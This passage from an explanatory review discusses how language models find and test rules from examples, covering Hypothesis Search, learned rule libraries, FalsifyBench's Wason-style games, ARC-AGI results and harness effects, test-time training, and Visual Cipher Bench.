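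*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. It starts from the Bayesian picture of a learner with a large space of possible rules, and uses a language model to search that space at two levels. The model first writes hypotheses in ordinary language, then programs that carry them out. Experiments that removed either level suggested that both help.

The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. Generating many hypotheses and several programs for each was enough to find good rules, but *Hypothesis Search* calls this potentially "extremely costly" and explores ways to narrow the search. With 50 hypotheses and eight programs for each, for example, a single puzzle requires 400 programs.

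How much sampling helps depends on how often the model proposes the right rule. If each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being right, 60 candidates will include the right rule 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will include it only 6% of the time, so there will usually be no correct rule for the test to find.

The test works best on tasks with detailed outputs. A program that guesses yes or no at random passes three demonstrations one time in eight, so about seven or eight out of 60 such programs would pass. If the output is a string of eight binary digits, a random guess matches a single demonstration only once in 256 tries, and practically none of the 60 would match all three. Real candidates aren't random guesses, though, and a wrong rule can pass every test if it is close to the right one or has been patched with exceptions.

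### Testing rules by the answers they lead to

A system can also test rules without turning them into programs. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) had a model write down each rule it used while solving many practice questions. In one task, the model had to work out how two members of a family are related, using rules such as "a brother's son is a nephew". The system then compared the model's answers with the correct ones and recorded how often the model used each rule and how often the answer was right when it did. Rules that scored high enough on both measures went into a library, which the team added to the prompt for new questions.

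A model can reach a right answer with a wrong rule, and when its answer is wrong, the answer alone doesn't show which rule was to blame. Counting how often each rule appears with a correct answer over many questions mostly solves this problem. Suppose each question needs three rules and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A correct rule then comes with a correct answer only 64% of the time, because the other two rules also have to be right. A wrong rule hardly ever comes with a correct answer, so even a fairly low cutoff for this rate separates correct rules from wrong ones.

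The models were the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The library raised GPT-4's average from 50.6% to 64.3% on family relations and from 57.4% to 78.4% on sums in bases 9, 11 and 16. The library had an advantage in these comparisons because it drew on 900 to 2,000 labelled questions, while the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt contained five worked examples.

GPT-3.5's results help separate finding rules from applying them. On family relations, its own library raised its score from 21.2% to 37.6%, and GPT-4's library raised it to 48.4%, so GPT-3.5 could use better rules than it could find. On the sums, its own library added only about three points, and GPT-4's did no better. GPT-3.5 probably made too many mistakes applying the rules for a better library to help.

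Zhu and colleagues expect the method to work only if the model already gets about 20% or more of the practice questions right. This is the same limit as before, because the system can only keep rules that the model sometimes produces.

### Do models try to refute their own guesses?

Both methods check rules against examples that someone else has chosen. A learner that chooses its own tests can keep a wrong rule indefinitely if it chooses poorly. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this in 1960 by asking people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried examples such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter always answered yes, because the real rule was "any increasing sequence". Trying 8, 9, 30 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but still gets a yes.

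*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 language models a word version of this game, since the models had very likely seen Wason's numbers in training. The player might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". On each turn, the player either proposes three more items and states the hypothesis it is testing, or guesses the rule. A second copy of the same model, which knows the rule, answers. The game ends with a correct guess or after 20 turns.

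A positive test uses items that fit the player's current hypothesis, and a negative test uses items that don't. If the hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can refute it. If it is too narrow, like "vertebrates", every positive test gets a yes, and only a negative test, such as three insects, can refute it. The team chose the opening items so that players would usually start too narrow.

GPT-5.2-Chat, the best model, found the rule in 75% of the 100 games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without special training in reasoning, found it in 41%, and GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found it in 12%. Between 66% and 82% of the non-reasoning models' tests were positive, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's. In a statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games, the odds of success were about a third lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of positive tests. Mistakes by the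 copy that gave the answers had no clear effect.

This is good evidence that models that try to refute their own rules succeed more often, but the experiment didn't test whether changing a model's testing habits would improve its results. Better models may both test more sensibly and propose better rules. Poor proposals were part of the problem. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Lost games also last longer, which gives a model more time to run out of sensible rules to propose.

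### The ARC-AGI record

The ARC Prize Foundation now maintains three versions of the ARC puzzles described earlier. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page calls the two versions with grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, tests of "passive" intelligence, because the solver gets all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to act to find out what the objects are, what each action does and how to win, so it has to choose its own experiments, as in Wason's game.

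Progress on the first version was slow and then sudden. François Chollet, who created ARC, recalled in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that scores went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the following scores for some models of 2026, in per cent:

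| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The best models have practically solved the first two versions. This is strong evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it exactly, although models like o3 had trained on the public puzzles, so the kind of rule wasn't new to them. The first three rows also show that a model that can do this with given examples may still fail when it has to gather the evidence itself.

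ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a player uses on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, so they aren't the share of games won. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6%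 to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, the score was above 98% at both effort levels.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. This harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the ideas behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material when it ran out of room. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

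These two changes let the model remember which rules it had considered and what happened when it tried them, but added no information about the games. A learner that forgets its rejected hypotheses will keep proposing them, so it makes sense that memory matters so much for this kind of induction.

### Playing by writing a program of the game

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better still with a harness called Schema, which extends the *Hypothesis Search* method to games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model decides which parts of the screen are objects, then writes a program that predicts how they change after each action. The system checks the program against the whole history of the game, and the model revises it when a prediction fails. Once the program works, the model can plan its moves by running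 it instead of using up real actions.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. The harness replayed any game with a score below 80, using more reasoning effort or a stronger model, and kept the better result. This must have raised the totals somewhat, but a second attempt is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 38.3% and 95.35%.

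Small models can use the same approach. A team called Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in 2026 with a 27-billion-parameter model that wrote and ran Python as it played. ARC Prize reports that the team's hand-built tools made the results worse, and that the model did better when it improvised its own.

But a model doesn't always need a computer to run its rules. OpenAI describes ARC Prize's official harness as having no tools, and ARC Prize describes the provider adapter as adding memory, not a place to run code. With this adapter, GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan ahead. The strongest models can evidently do much of the proposing, checking and revising in text, whereas the models of 2023 could often write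 a correct rule but not follow it.

### Fixed weights and training on the puzzles

Only some ARC results come from in-context learning, in which the model's weights stay fixed. The results of GPT-6 Astra and Schema qualify, because calling a model through a provider's service doesn't change its weights, however much text it generates or keeps in memory. Other systems use test-time training, which changes the weights after the system receives the test puzzles.

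In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, for example, Vakde starts with a small, untrained transformer. When the test begins, he trains it on the demonstrated pairs from both the practice and test puzzles, but the final answers to the test puzzles stay hidden. Each puzzle has its own adjustable numbers, where the network can store what is particular to that puzzle. The system may well be doing induction, but it stores what it learns from the demonstrations in its weights.

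The table shows how some well-known results divide.

| System | Score | Weights during the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with provider adapter | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema | 95.35% on ARC-AGI-3, public games | fixed |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% on ARC-AGI-1 | trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations |
| CompressARC | 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 | trained separately on each puzzle |
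| Winner of ARC Prize 2025 | 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations |
| Winner of ARC Prize 2026 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 | unclear |

The model o3 differs from the trained systems in the table. It had trained on public ARC puzzles, but its weights stayed fixed while it solved the test puzzles, so its results still count as in-context learning.

The last two rows come from an annual competition in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't call the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner cost $0.20 per task. The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

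Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", which can mean changing the weights or adjusting to a puzzle in other ways. Chen's score shows that an inexpensive system can find almost all of these rules, but it is evidence about in-context learning only if the weights stayed fixed.

### Rules hidden in drawings

*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such success carries over to puzzles in an unfamiliar form. Its 40 original puzzles each consist of one to three black-and-white drawings. The model isn't told which parts of a drawing are examples, what to do with them or what form the answer takes. It has an hour and can write and run Python, but it gets no feedback on whether an idea is right, and only the exact answer counts.

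Ten of the puzzles require the model to find a rule that holds only in that puzzle. Eight models were tested at various effort levels, and each of the 29 combinations of model and effort level tried each of these puzzles three times. They succeeded in 5 of 870 attempts, or 0.6%, and some of the five were guesses at a word that suited the puzzle's theme. Even the three strongest models in the test, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in only four of their 450 attempts. At maximum effort, Astra solved 80% of the puzzles about folding, rotating and similar operations, but none of those that required finding a rule.

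The team then gave three OpenAI models hints on ten of the 40 puzzles, including three of the rule puzzles. A "mechanism hint" stated the rule in a sentence or two. In one puzzle, for instance, it explained how a counter goes down in each round and which letters then move around a ring. A "representation hint" explained what the symbols in the drawing stood for but left out the rule. Each model tried each puzzle three times under each condition, which gives 27 attempts on the rule puzzles:

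| Hint | Correct on rule puzzles | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 27 | 0 |
| Representation only | 1 of 27 | 3.7 |
| Mechanism only | 23 of 27 | 85.2 |
| Both | 24 of 27 | 88.9 |

GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three models, got only five answers right across all ten puzzles with the mechanism hint. The three models together got 23 right on the rule puzzles, so Astra and Sol must have been right on all 18 of their attempts. These two stronger models made no mistakes in applying the rule when given it, but made no progress without it.

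Hong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is finding rules. In the failed attempts they examined, most wrong answers came when a model found a rule that fit some of the examples and didn't check it against the rest. Models that ran out of time had often searched through standard families of rules that nothing in the drawing suggested. In successful attempts, the model wrote down several candidate rules, turned every example into a test in code and discarded the candidates that failed. All the models had the tools to do this but rarely did.

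Poor vision could still explain part of the failure, even though the models could see well enough to apply the rule once they had it, and telling them what the symbols meant hardly helped. Finding a rule requires more accurate vision than applying it, because the model has to read every detail of every example correctly, not just the details the rule uses. Testing a proposed rule adds to the problem, because a misread example can eliminate the right rule. If a model has a 10% chance of misreading each of four examples, the right rule will fail the test about a third of the time. Giving the models the same puzzles as text would help show how much of the failure is due to vision.

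Another limitation is that the 85.2% figure comes from only three puzzles, and repeated attempts at one puzzle are less informative than attempts at different ones. The puzzles are also deliberately hard. Experts confirmed that each has a single answer that follows from the drawings, but they could see the solutions, so their approval doesn't show how often people would find the rules unaided. The hint experiment is strong evidence that finding the rule was the obstacle in these three puzzles, but it is much less certain how common such failures are on other tasks.

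Several differences probably explain the contrast with ARC. An ARC puzzle marks which grids are examples and which is the test, the models can read the grids as text, and thousands of similar puzzles are public. In ARC-AGI-3, the game also responds to every action, so a wrong rule soon leads to a failed prediction. A model working on a drawing has to organise the examples and create the tests itself.

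### Is it the model or the system that does the induction?

When a model writes programs and a computer runs them, the three steps of the earlier example are divided between them. The model proposes the rules, and the computer does most of the choosing and applies the chosen rule. If the model decides for itself to write a test and run it, it seems reasonable to say that the model reasons inductively, and not just the system as a whole. A Python interpreter contains no information about the rule in a particular puzzle, and we don't usually deny that a person has worked something out because they used pencil and paper.

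The case is different if the harness contains ideas about the puzzles. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness hand-designed for ARC-AGI-3. It scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had evidently done much of the induction before the model started. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation similarly says that the testers keep the standard harness plain to avoid putting any special human intelligence into it.

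A search program can also do some induction without a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that looks for the shortest program that accounts for a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Its designers supplied the basic concepts for it to combine, much as pre-training does for a language model. The best language models score far higher, which suggests that good proposals contribute more than testing does, though a system still needs some way to reject bad proposals in order to benefit from good ones.

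Plain harnesses don't resolve this either, because choosing to delete a model's memory also affects the result. Chollet accepted this after OpenAI changed its two settings. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

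The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. In Faisal's figures for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Astra's lower score measures how well it finds rules when it must decide what to write down, and the higher one measures how well it does when it can keep its own reasoning, so neither is its "true" ability. For a user who needs exact answers, the relevant score is the complete system's score on puzzles that neither the model nor the designers of its harness had seen.
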